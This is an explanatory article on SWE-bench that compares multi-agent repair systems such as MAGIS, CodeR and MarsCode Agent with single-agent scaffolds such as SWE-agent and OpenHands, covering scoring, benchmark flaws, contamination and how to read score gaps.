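# Role-split multi-agent systems and single-agent scaffolds on SWE-bench: what the scores show

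## How SWE-bench scores a repair and how the two kinds of agent work

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that repair software. Each task is a real problem reported on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, and the system has to change the project's code to fix the problem. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench*, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. In their main test, the best model, Claude 2, solved just under 2% of them.

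Scores rose once developers built better scaffolds around the models. A scaffold is the program that calls a language model, known as the backbone model, and it consists of prompts, tools, control flow and limits. In 2024 two kinds of scaffold competed. Some, such as SWE-agent, had one model carry out the whole repair. Others, including *MAGIS* (2024), CodeR and MarsCode Agent, divided the repair among several agents with separate jobs, roughly as a company divides work between developers and testers. Their papers reported higher scores than single agents achieved. It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether dividing the work caused the improvement, because the systems also differed in their tools and sometimes in their backbone model.

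### What a task contains and how the tests decide

Jimenez and colleagues built the tasks from merged pull requests, code changes that a contributor proposed and the project accepted. They began with about 90,000 and kept those that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's test files and made at least one failing test pass. Each task consists of the code before the fix, the text of the issue, the developers' own fix (the "gold patch"), and the tests that came with that fix.

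The system receives only the issue text, which averages 195 words, and the code, which averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. It returns a patch, a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. The scoring program then restores the old code, installs the project, adds the developers' tests, applies the patch and runs the tests.

SWE-bench scores a patch by running two lists of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix, so they check that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch broke nothing else. A typical task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. All of them must pass, and a test missing from the log counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but fails one pass-to-pass test scores the same as an empty patch. The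 resolved rate is the share of issues for which the submitted patch passes every test.

The tests are "hidden" only in that the system does not get them during its run. The projects, their fixes and their tests are all public.

### The full set, Lite and Verified

Running all 2,294 tasks is expensive, so most comparisons use one of two smaller sets.

| Set | Issues | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,294 | Every pull request that passed the original filters |
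| Lite | 300 | The fix edits one existing file in at most three places; the issue text has at least 40 words and no images or outside links |
| Verified | 500 | Human reviewers found no serious fault in the issue text or the tests |

The SWE-bench site describes Lite's tasks as more self-contained and lists the filters used to select them, including one that limits repairs to a single file. CodeR, MarsCode Agent and SWE-agent all have entries on Lite. If dividing work among roles helps mainly with repairs that span many files, Lite scores cannot show that benefit.

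Verified addresses a different concern, that many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers screened 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the full set, with three reviewers per task. One serious objection was enough to drop a task, and 68.3% were dropped. Reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for vague issue texts. In one scikit-learn task, the test requires a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers settled on in a discussion the system never receives.

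A score on one SWE-bench set is a poor guide to the score on another. OpenAI found that GPT-4o with its best open-source scaffold resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. The rate is higher on Verified partly because its tasks are easier and partly because it leaves out impossible ones. Easier tasks don't explain the whole increase, since the rate also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

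### What the system gets to start with

Two settings change the difficulty of a task before any agent does anything.

Scores depend partly on whether the system has to find the right files. In what Jimenez and colleagues call the "oracle" setting, the model receives the files that the developers edited. Claude 2 resolved 4.80% of issues in this setting, against 1.97% when a keyword search picked the files. It resolved 5.93% when the oracle files were cut down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. Claude 2, a 2023 model, therefore usually failed to write the fix even when shown where it belonged, and its success rate fell by more than half when the files had to be found first (fault localization).

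The other setting is whether the system receives hints, which are comments that developers wrote before work on the fix began. These can contain a diagnosis or a sketch of the solution. Jimenez and colleagues collected hints but did not use them in their own experiments. *MAGIS* reports a resolved rate of 13.94% with hints and 10.28% without, a drop of more than a quarter.

This affects the best-known claim for that system, that it multiplied plain GPT-4's score by eight. The ratio fits the 1.74% that Jimenez and colleagues measured for GPT-4 when they gave it the correct files but no hints. When neither system gets hints, the factor is about six. The baseline also rests on little data, because GPT-4 ran on only 574 issues, a quarter of the benchmark, and resolved ten.

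### One bug, two designs

A model's score depends heavily on its scaffold. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that only retrieved files to 28.3% with CodeR.

A single-loop agent is one model that chooses actions one at a time and keeps a single history of what it has seen and done. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, describes a simple example. The model can run shell commands and use tools to view and edit files. It takes an action, reads the output, and takes the next until it submits or runs out of its token budget.

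A role-split system divides the repair among several agents, each with one part, such as locating the bug, editing the code or testing the fix. Each agent has its own prompt and tools. It also has its own history, so its findings reach the next agent only through a hand-off, which is a message or summary.

A small bug in Django, a framework for building websites, illustrates the difference. Django's login function, `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, queried the database even when the caller supplied no username. The developers' fix, reprinted in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), makes the function return immediately if the username or password is missing.

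Some websites identify people by a field other than the username, such as an email address. On those sites, the function can start with an empty username and then fill it in from that field. The new check has to come after that step, because at the very top it would block people who log in by email.

Simplified, a single-loop agent might proceed like this:

1. The prompt holds the issue text and a description of the tools. The model searches the code for `authenticate` and gets back a list of files.
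2. It opens `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. The whole function is now in its history, including the lines that fill in a missing username.
3. It writes a short script that calls the function without a username and counts the database queries. The count is one, so the bug is there.
4. It puts the check at the top of the function. The script now counts zero.
5. It runs the project's existing login tests, and one that logs in by email fails. The model still has the function's text in its history, moves the check down, reruns the tests and submits.

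A single agent doesn't have to pass information to another agent. But its history also holds the search results, the script and the failed attempt, and the scaffold sends all of it back to the model at every turn. Epoch AI points out that total token use therefore grows with roughly the square of the number of turns.

In a role-split system with three agents, the same repair might look like this:

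| Agent | What it sees | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Locating | The issue text, and the files it opens with search tools | The file, the function and a one-line diagnosis: return early when the username is missing |
| Editing | The issue text, that message and perhaps the function's code | A patch |
| Testing | The issue text, the patch and a shell | A pass, or a summary of the test that failed |

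The locating agent has read the lines about the other login field, and the editing agent receives them too if the hand-off includes the function's full code. If the hand-off includes only the diagnosis, the editing agent has to open the file again or risk placing the check too early. The testing agent may then catch the mistake, but its summary has to explain the failure well enough for an agent that did not see the test run.

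In exchange, the editing agent gets a short prompt that leaves out unsuccessful steps, which probably helped the models of 2023. When Jimenez and colleagues raised the amount of retrieved code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments), the search found 51% of the right files on average instead of 30%, but Claude 2's resolved rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Those tests used single prompts filled with search results, though, so they are weak evidence of how a later model handles a history that it built up itself.

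In a fixed pipeline, the programmer sets the order of the repair stages, and no agent chooses the next step. For the Django bug, the pipeline would first show the model the project's file tree and ask for likely files. It would then show the function headings in those files, ask the model to choose functions, show their code, and ask for the edit. Agentless, a repair system from 2024, popularised this approach. A fixed pipeline can resemble a role-split system because both have a locating stage and an editing stage, but in a role-split system the agents decide what to do next.

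### How to read a gap between two scores

A score of 28% on Lite means the system resolved 84 of 300 issues. The same system would have scored somewhat differently on another 300 similar issues. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the resolved rate and n is the number of issues. It is 2.6 percentage points for a score of 28% on 300 issues and 2.2 for 50% on 500. A score normally falls within two standard errors of its long-run value, so 28% on Lite is compatible with a long-run value of about 23% to 33%.

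If two such scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference rises to about 3.7 points, so a lead of three or four points means very little. But two systems on Lite face the same 300 issues, and on most of them both succeed or both fail. The evidence about which system is better comes only from the issues that one resolved and the other did not.

Suppose system A resolves 85 issues and system B resolves 76, a gap of three percentage points. If both resolve 70 of the same issues, A alone resolves 15 and B alone resolves 6. A fair coin tossed 21 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so A's lead is suggestive. With the same scores but only 46 shared successes, A alone resolves 39 and B alone resolves 30, and 69 tosses give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

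Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, found complete public issue-by-issue records for 107 of the 119 systems on the Verified leaderboard, so the data for this kind of comparison exist.

Some gaps are large enough to be meaningful even by the cruder method. CodeR resolved 85 Lite issues, and SWE-agent resolved 54 with the same version of GPT-4. The difference is 10.3 percentage points, about three standard errors, so luck in the choice of issues is a poor explanation. Something in CodeR's scaffold helped, but the difference in scores doesn't show what it was.

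The formula is also a little optimistic because it treats issues as independent. Django alone supplies 850 of the 2,294, so a scaffold that happens to suit Django gains on many issues at once. Each leaderboard entry covered in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) came from a pull request in which a team submitted its own results. SWE-rebench, a project that collects fresh tasks of the same kind, warns that teams can report the best of several attempts as if it were a single one. It also stresses that an agent's result on the same issue can change from run to run.

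According to the SWE-bench site, the Verified leaderboard includes simple agent loops, retrieval systems, and systems that make several attempts and review them. The default view now shows how every model scores in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. This is a good way to compare models, but testing role-splitting requires running one model in several scaffolds.

### What stricter tests did to the scores

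SWE-bench scoring treats a patch as correct if it passes the tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that such patches were often incorrect. They had GPT-4o write additional tests for each issue and ran them on both the developers' fix and the agents' patches. When the two behaved differently, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand.

In one task from seaborn, a plotting library, a faulty patch passed the original test. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data, and the test removes values from x and y together. The patch, submitted by an agent from IBM, handles that case but stops with an error when only x has a missing value.

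Yu and colleagues also fixed the program that reads test results from the logs, because it misread some test names. Together the two corrections exposed 176 wrong patches on Lite and 169 on Verified that had counted as successes. On Lite, 18 of 44 leaderboard positions changed.

| System | Original Lite score | Corrected score | Issues lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeR, GPT-4 (1106) | 28.33% | 26.67% | 5 |
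| MarsCode Agent | 39.33% | 38.00% | 4 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4 (1106) | 18.00% | 17.33% | 2 |

CodeR's lead over SWE-agent shrinks from 31 issues to 28, so the role-split systems' advantage did not depend on patches that merely satisfied weak tests, or at least not on ones this method can detect. The method can only produce tests for issues that some agent had already "resolved", and its extra tests can detect wrong patches that passed but not correct patches that failed.

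### Where the benchmark stands

The opposite error was the bigger problem at the top of the leaderboard. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created Verified with the SWE-bench researchers, stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

Its staff had selected the 138 Verified tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers had reviewed each one. They judged 59.4% of these tasks to be seriously flawed. In 35.5%, the tests require implementation details that a correct solution need not share. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. The original 2023 filters were supposed to remove tasks of this kind. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests check behaviour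 that the issue never mentions.

The 59.4% applies only to hard tasks, but it still amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified. That is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A system that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that the models had seen the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, and all three could reproduce parts of task texts or fixes from memory. In one example, the Django login bug, GPT-5.2 named the file, the function and the missing check from the task's number and a fragment of its title. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, which slightly overstates the match, because the printed answer puts the check at the top of the function, where it would lock out people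 who log in by email. The answer is still convincing evidence that the model had seen the fix before.

A two-point difference between recent systems scoring near 80% is hard to interpret. The standard error at that level is 1.8 points, and a lucky guess or memorization of the original code can help solve many of the remaining issues. Comparisons between different backbone models are the hardest to interpret because each model may have memorized different tasks.

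Contamination distorts a comparison of one agent with several less when both run on the same backbone, since both designs draw on the same memorized data, but it can still hide a real effect. If the model has already memorized which file to edit, an agent that searches for that file adds little. A finding that role-splitting makes no difference on Verified with a 2026 model is therefore weak evidence about code the model has never seen. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found some contamination, but less than on Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

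## The case for separate roles: MAGIS, CodeR and MarsCode Agent

The teams that split repair among several agents in 2024 were working around weaknesses in their models. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, but resolved under 2% of SWE-bench issues even with the correct files in its prompt. It was far better at writing a new function than at changing an old one in a large project. *MAGIS* starts from this gap, and CodeR and MarsCode Agent are based on similar reasoning. The teams thought that if the whole repair was too much for the model, a program could break it into jobs the model could already do.

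### The argument for dividing the work

An agent picks each step from a list of actions, such as opening a file or running a test, and a longer list gives it more ways to choose badly. *CODER* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with 23 kinds of action, including ten from SWE-agent and seven from AutoCodeRover, a repair system built around code search. Because the list is long, each agent handles one part of the repair and can use only some of the actions. *MarsCode Agent* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) restricts its agents' tools in the same way, to make each stage easier and the results more stable. Neither paper measures whether a model chooses worse from a longer list. A single agent with ten actions hardly has this problem, so the argument supports a fairly narrow claim, that separate roles let designers add tools without making the model's choices harder.

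Chen and colleagues also disliked how single agents decide each step from the result of the last one. They preferred a plan made at the start, built from small tasks of a kind that models are trained on. They doubted that a model would still follow a plan in its prompt thirty steps later, so they had the program enforce the plan instead. That probably makes the system more predictable, but it doesn't require several agents, because a program could lead one agent with one history through the same stages.

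The argument from context length had better evidence in early 2024. *MAGIS* cites the finding by Jimenez and colleagues that Claude 2 resolved fewer issues when its prompt held more retrieved code, along with other studies in which models did worse on long inputs. Dividing the repair keeps each agent's input short. CodeR goes further by showing each agent except the Manager only that agent's last five steps. Of the arguments for separate roles, this one depends most on the model, and it weakens as models get better at handling long inputs.

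Another reason to separate roles is that one agent can review another's work. MAGIS gives each Developer agent its own reviewer, much as human teams have one person check another's changes. According to the MAGIS paper, human developers can wait up to 96 hours for review comments, whereas an agent can respond at once. A reviewer with a separate history also doesn't see the reasoning that led to a bad patch, so it may be less inclined to accept the patch. But both agents run on GPT-4, so the reviewer can miss the same errors as the Developer.

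Chen and colleagues describe three problems with multi-agent systems. Agents that talk freely may go round in circles, messages between agents lose information, and a complicated plan is hard to follow when many agents take part. They present CodeR as an answer to all three. Its enforced plan does address aimless talk and agents that stray from the plan, but it doesn't obviously address lost information, since each agent still passes on a summary of its work.

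### MAGIS: one Developer for each file

MAGIS followed a study of why GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2 failed even when they had the correct files. The study compared the lines each model changed with the lines changed in the developers' fix. If the fix changes lines 100 to 109 and the model changes lines 105 to 120, the model has changed five of the fix's ten lines, a coverage of 0.5. For all three models the most common coverage was close to zero, so they were mostly editing the wrong part of the file.

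Claude 2 was more likely to resolve an issue when its coverage was higher, but the other two models resolved too few issues for a reliable estimate. The measure counts a working fix elsewhere as a miss, so it somewhat understates how well the models found lines.

The models also did worse on issues whose fix touches several files. For GPT-4 the regression coefficient is −25.15 per file. It is probably so extreme because GPT-4 resolved only ten issues, most likely all with single-file fixes. *MAGIS* lists the number of changed functions as a second measure of difficulty, but its figures match those for files exactly for all three models. That looks like a copying error, so I would not count it as separate evidence.

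These results suggested that each agent should change only one file and choose which lines to edit before writing any code. MAGIS applies both rules with four kinds of agent.

The Repository Custodian finds the files. It ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by how often it contains the words of the query and how rare those words are, and keeps the top few. Many of these are irrelevant, so the Custodian uses GPT-4 to judge from a summary of each file whether it matters to the issue, and drops those that don't. It stores the summaries because sending whole files every time would be expensive. If the same version of a file comes up again, the Custodian reuses its summary. For a newer version, GPT-4 describes only the changes, as in a commit message, and the Custodian adds that description to the old summary. This should cut the cost considerably on SWE-bench, where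 hundreds of tasks come from successive versions of the same project.

For each remaining file, the Manager writes a task and a role description for a Developer to carry it out, so the team differs from issue to issue. The Manager then opens a kick-off meeting, the Developers speak in turn, and the Manager sums up. They use the meeting to check that the tasks together resolve the issue and to decide which can run in parallel and which have to wait. Afterwards the Developers adjust their role descriptions, and the Manager writes the work plan as program code, which the system runs.

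*MAGIS* prints one such meeting in full. The issue concerns Django's database migrations, which failed on SQLite when a table's name already had quotation marks around it. The Manager, "Oliver CodeLead", recruited two Developers, "Django Database Specialist" and "Alex Rossini", and the three agreed that the specialist should go first, which was useful because the two tasks touched related code. Much of the rest is office talk, such as both Developers confirming that they have the access permissions they need and the Manager proposing regular check-ins, although the published algorithm has no step for them.

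Each Developer next writes a role description for its own Quality Assurance (QA) Engineer, and the pair work through a loop:

1. The Developer reads the task and the file and names the ranges of lines to change.
2. The program cuts those lines out, and the Developer writes replacements for them.
3. The program puts the new lines in place and computes the difference between the old file and the new one.
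4. The QA Engineer reads the task and that difference, writes a comment, and accepts or rejects the change.
5. After a rejection, the program adds the comment to the task and the loop starts again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

In the SQLite example, the specialist's change passed review on the first attempt, and the second Developer's change passed on the third. The combined patch passed the hidden tests.

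The QA Engineer can catch real mistakes. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a clustering algorithm gave slightly different results depending on how many jobs ran in parallel. The original code ran the algorithm several times and kept the best result, but the Developer's first patch ran it only once. The QA Engineer objected that a single run could give worse results, and the revised patch passed. This mistake was visible in the changed lines. The QA Engineer runs no tests in the published algorithm, so it would have a harder time with the Django login bug, where a check at the top of the function looks correct but fails when someone logs in by email.

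MAGIS's headline score of 13.94% corresponds to 80 of 574 issues. In that run MAGIS received the correct files as well as the hints, so the Custodian's search did not help find them. In a separate test, the search retrieved more of the right files than BM25 for any given number of files. The successful patches changed 1.02 files on average and never more than two, so only one or two of the 80 changed a second file. A team of Developers therefore had little to coordinate on nearly all the issues that MAGIS resolved.

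### CodeR: a plan that the program enforces

In MAGIS, the Manager agent creates a team and a schedule for each issue. CodeR has a fixed set of five agents, and its designers wrote the plans they follow.

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Manager | Chooses a plan, reads the final report, then submits the patch, tries a new plan or gives up |
| Reproducer | Writes a script that triggers the bug |
| Fault Localizer | Identifies the code most likely to contain the bug |
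| Editor | Searches for more context and edits the code |
| Verifier | Runs the script and the project's existing tests |

In CodeR, only the Manager can choose a plan or submit a patch. All five agents can use basic shell commands such as `grep` and `cat`, so their actions are less restricted than you would expect from the argument for limiting them. Chen and colleagues also added an action of their own that fetches the most similar other issue and the patch that resolved it, which could help a single agent just as well.

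A plan in CodeR is a task graph, which the program reads from a file in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Much simplified, the start of Plan A looks like this:

```json
{
  "Plan A": {
    "entry": "Reproducer",
    "roles": [
      {
        "name": "Reproducer",
        "task": "Write and run a script that shows the bug",
        "downstream": {
          "succeed": "Fault Localizer",
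          "fail": "Editor"
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The "entry" field names the agent that starts, and "task" holds its instructions. The "downstream" field holds the edges of the graph, one for success and one for failure. If the Reproducer succeeds, the Fault Localizer, which needs a failing test, comes next. If the Reproducer fails, the program skips the Fault Localizer and tells the Editor that the bug could not be reproduced. Each agent chooses its own actions within its task, then writes a report for the next agent. The plan ends when control returns to the Manager or when the run exceeds its budget, which Chen and colleagues set at $8 per issue.

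This arrangement makes it easy to add or change a plan without touching the agents' code. Chen and colleagues wrote four:

- Plan A runs the Reproducer, Fault Localizer, Editor and Verifier in order, with no loop.
- Plan B tries to fix simple issues directly.
- Plan C sends test results back for another round of editing.
- Plan D starts from a test that is known to be correct for the issue.

CodeR's evaluation used only Plans A and B, to save money and time. In the run that produced its headline score, a failed patch therefore could not go straight back to the Editor. On the Django login bug, the Verifier could run the existing login tests and see the email login fail, but its report would go to the Manager, which would have to start a new plan. The Manager's planning amounted to choosing between two prepared procedures. CodeR was therefore closer to a fixed pipeline than its five job titles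 suggest, although the agents still decided how to carry out each stage.

### How CodeR ranks suspicious code

The Fault Localizer combines two sources of evidence. One is test coverage, a record of which lines each test runs. A line is suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests mostly don't. CodeR measures this with the Ochiai formula, a standard one in research on debugging:

Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

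Here f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. If the Reproducer's script is the only failing test, every line it runs scores 1/√(1 + p).

The other source is the issue text. CodeR computes the BM25 relevance of each file to the issue and divides it by the total for all files, which gives each file a share between 0 and 1. It then adds the two numbers with a weight λ:

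Score = λ × Ochiai + (1 − λ) × BM25 share

Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.99. Suppose the script for the Django login bug runs three pieces of code, with invented numbers:

| Code | Passing tests that run it | Ochiai | BM25 share of its file | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `authenticate`, the login function | 3 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.4954 |
| `get_by_natural_key`, which looks up the user | 3 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.4951 |
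| General code for database queries | 99 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0992 |

The general database code runs in almost every test, so its suspicion score is low. The two login functions tie on coverage because the same tests run both. The issue text breaks the tie in favour of `authenticate`. Its weight is only 0.01, so it can do little more than break ties.

Combining coverage data with the issue text helped modestly. On the 104 issues for which Chen and colleagues had coverage data, precision for the top-ranked function was 6.63% with coverage alone, 12.27% with the issue text alone and 16.49% with both. For the top ten functions, the combination was hardly better than the text alone, at 43.15% against 42.98%. The researchers had chosen the weight, λ, after a trial on ten issues in which almost any value between 0 and 1 worked equally well. On the 104 issues, a weight of 0.1 gave a slightly better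 first choice than 0.99.

CodeR's method uses coverage data, but this was also missing for nearly two-thirds of the issues in Lite. The Reproducer produced a runnable script for 140 issues, and only 104 of those scripts covered any of the project's code.

### MarsCode Agent: two routes to a patch

Liu and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, built two repair procedures into MarsCode Agent because issues vary. Some bugs become clear only when someone runs the code and tracks its variables, while others need only careful reading. One agent chooses which procedure to use.

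A Searcher first collects code related to the issue. The Planner then reads that code and assigns the issue to either the dynamic or the static route.

On the dynamic route, a Reproducer writes a script that triggers the bug and confirms in an isolated environment that it works. The Tester runs the script and gives the error output to the Programmer, which edits the code and asks for another test. If the bug is still there, the Tester returns the new output, and the Programmer can keep adjusting its patch or reset the code and start again. The route ends when the Tester confirms the repair. CodeR's Plan C includes the same kind of loop, but the CodeR experiment left it out.

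On the static route, no agent runs the code. The Editor agent writes several candidate patches in a single model call, using the code the Searcher found. The program converts the candidates to a standard form so that differences in layout don't matter, and the model merges them and votes for the best. Liu and colleagues modelled this route, one of the system's two, on *Agentless* (2024), a fixed pipeline designed to work without agents.

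That half did most of the work. In the run that Liu and colleagues describe, MarsCode Agent resolved 102 of the 300 Lite issues:

| Route | Issues sent | Resolved | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 84 | 32 | 38.1% |
| Static | 216 | 70 | 32.4% |

The MarsCode Agent paper attributes the higher success rate on the dynamic route to reproducing the bug and testing the patch. The table supports this only weakly, because the Planner sent different issues down each route and may have sent easier ones down the dynamic route. The gap of 5.7 percentage points is also smaller than its standard error of about 6 points. The table shows more clearly that over two-thirds of the successes came from the static route, where no second agent tests or reviews the patch.

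### The tools behind MarsCode Agent

Much of the engineering in MarsCode Agent went into tools. The largest is a code knowledge graph of the project. Its nodes are functions, classes, variables and files, and its links represent function calls, variable references and class inheritance. To answer an agent's question, the system searches the graph for code entities that a model identifies in the question, for entries with a similar meaning, and for keywords. A ranking model then merges the three lists of results.

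The graph covers only the project, and it can confuse entities that share a name. For these cases the agents use a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump from a function's name to its definition. A language server expects an exact line and column, but models are bad at counting columns, so the tool accepts a line number and looks for the name on or near that line.

With these tools, the agents retrieved the right file for 265 of the 300 issues and at least part of the right passage for 206. The measure is generous, since the right file counts as found if it appears anywhere among the files retrieved. Even so, the agents resolved only 102 issues, about half as many as the 206, which suggests that writing a correct fix remained hard after the search succeeded.

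Part of the difficulty was getting an edit into the file intact, and Liu and colleagues tried several formats that failed. When asked for a patch in the standard format, the models miscounted the line numbers. Rewriting the whole file avoided counting but cost too much. When asked for the first and last lines to replace, models including GPT-4 often got the range wrong, which duplicated or deleted lines.

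MAGIS uses that last method, with GPT-4. Over 97% of its patches applied without error, but this is little evidence that it chose the right lines, because the program builds the patch itself and a patch that replaces the wrong lines also applies without error.

AutoDiff is the edit format that worked for MarsCode Agent. Liu and colleagues adapted it from the coding tool Aider. The agent gives the file's path, the code to replace and the new code, between markers like those the version-control program Git uses to show conflicting edits. For the Django login bug, the agent would copy the lines that fill in a missing username, then write them again with the new check underneath. AutoDiff finds the passage in the file that most resembles the copied code, replaces it and corrects the indentation. The language server checks the file before and after the edit, and if the edit introduced new errors,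 the agent has to revise it.

A single agent could use all of these tools, including the graph and AutoDiff, so a high score for MarsCode Agent is partly due to its tools.

### MASAI and the headline scores

Microsoft researchers published a similar idea in the same month as CodeR. *MASAI* (Arora, Sonwane and colleagues, 2024) divides the repair among five agents. One works out how to write and run a test in the project, one reproduces the bug, one finds the code to edit, one writes five candidate patches, and one ranks them using the results of the reproduction test. The agents pass their outputs to one another as input rather than holding conversations. Arora and colleagues wanted shorter histories and the freedom to use a different method for each job. The first three agents explore the project step by step, while the patch writer receives the located code and has no tools.

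| System | Date | Issues | Backbone model | Input beyond the issue and code | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIS | March 2024 | 574 from the full set | GPT-4 | Correct files and hints | 13.94% |
| MAGIS | 2024 | Lite | GPT-4 | Hints | 25.33% |
| MAGIS | 2024 | Lite | GPT-4 | No hints | 16.67% |
| CodeR | June 2024 | Lite | GPT-4 (1106) | Test commands, probably | 28.33% |
| MASAI | June 2024 | Lite | GPT-4o | None | 28.33% |
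| MarsCode Agent | September 2024 | Lite | Not stated | None stated | 34.00% |
| MarsCode Agent, later entry | Late 2024 | Lite | Not stated | None stated | 39.33% |

Hints account for a large part of MAGIS's score on Lite. It resolved 76 issues with them and 50 without them, while SWE-agent, a single agent, resolved 54.

The entry for CodeR is based on Arora and colleagues' observation that its logs don't show its agents finding out how to run each project's tests, which a system must know to collect coverage data. Somebody probably supplied the commands, which would spare CodeR a job that MASAI gives to a separate agent. Chen and colleagues measured a slightly lower score, 27.33%, when they evaluated CodeR's patches in their own environment. There is a similar discrepancy for MASAI, which *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) lists at 27.33% on Lite. A difference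 of three issues in either direction doesn't change how the two systems compare.

MarsCode Agent's scores are the highest in the table and the hardest to interpret. Chen and colleagues listed it at 22% with GPT-4o in June 2024. Liu and colleagues reported 34% a few months later without naming the model, and *Agentless* lists 39.33%, also without a model. ByteDance's October 2024 post, *MarsCode Agent is ranked 1st place in SWE-bench Lite*, gives neither a score nor a model. Martinez and Franch put the best GPT-4o result on Lite at 39.33%, which matches the score in *Agentless*, so all three versions may have used GPT-4o. If so, the 17-point rise came from changes to the scaffold, but ByteDance has not published what changed between versions.

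## The case for a single agent: SWE-agent, OpenHands and shared context

SWE-agent came out months before MarsCode Agent and also focused on tools, but for one agent with one history. The SWE-agent paper argues that GPT-4 did badly at repair partly because programmers' tools suit people better than models. A shell command such as `grep` has dozens of options and can return thousands of lines. A person skims past the irrelevant lines, but a model has to process them all.

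### SWE-agent: one loop with purpose-built commands

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a single-loop agent that works in a Linux shell and writes a short thought and one command at each step. The run ends when the model submits its patch or has spent $4. If it reaches the spending limit first, the program submits whatever edits exist.

Ordinary shell commands still work, but the prompt also teaches the model a small set of new ones:

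| Job | Commands | How they behave |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | `find_file`, `search_dir`, `search_file` | List up to 50 matches; above that, show none and ask for a narrower search |
| Viewing | `open`, `goto`, `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` | Show 100 numbered lines and say how many lie above and below |
| Editing | `edit` | Replaces a range of lines and shows the result |

The `edit` command includes a linter, a program that checks code for errors. If an edit to Django's login function had the wrong indentation, SWE-agent would discard it, show the model the error and prompt it to try again. In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, GPT-4 made at least one edit that the linter rejected. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

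Yang and colleagues ran ablations of the design on the 300 SWE-bench Lite issues, all with GPT-4 Turbo. The prompt normally includes a worked example of a repair, which they call the "demonstration".

| Version | Resolved rate | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% | 54 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | 49 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 47 |
| No linter | 15.0% | 45 |
| Full history instead of the last five outputs | 15.0% | 45 |
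| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | 43 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | 38 |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% | 36 |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% | 31 |
| Plain shell | 11.0% | 33 |
| Plain shell, no demonstration | 7.3% | 22 |

The paper's introduction reports a gain of 10.7 percentage points over a plain shell, but the shell agent in that comparison had no demonstration. When both agents have one, the gain is 7 points, or 21 issues. This is about 2.4 standard errors, so the interface probably did help. The 3-point differences are nine issues each and much less certain.

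Editing mattered most, but the search result is more surprising. Search commands that showed matches one at a time led to worse results than having no search commands at all, because the model tended to step through every match until it used up its budget or context window. An extra tool can therefore hurt a single agent, as CodeR's designers feared, but here the problem was how the tool worked, not how many tools the agent had.

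Changing the commands, while keeping the same version of GPT-4 and adding no second agent, moved the score by two-thirds as much as CodeR's lead over SWE-agent. CodeR reuses ten of SWE-agent's actions, so part of its score depends on SWE-agent's work.

SWE-agent worked in an order close to CodeR's Plan A, although no program enforced those stages. It usually began by writing a script to reproduce the bug or by searching for the code, and from about the fifth step it mostly alternated between editing and running code. About half of its failures (52%) were fixes that didn't solve the problem or were too specific, and another 23.4% were chains of failed edits. GPT-4o labelled the failures and agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 87% of a sample. A separate locating agent would not obviously have prevented either kind of failure.

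### OpenHands: acting by writing code

OpenHands, an open-source platform first called OpenDevin, went further towards general tools. Its main agent follows a design called CodeAct, in which the model acts by writing code. In *OpenHands*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) give it three basic actions: running Python, running a shell command and controlling a web browser. Code can express almost any operation, so the designers don't need a separate action for each one. They add a ready-made function only when the model couldn't easily write it, as with editing particular lines of a file, or when the function calls another model.

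Every action and its result go into a single history, which OpenHands calls the event stream.

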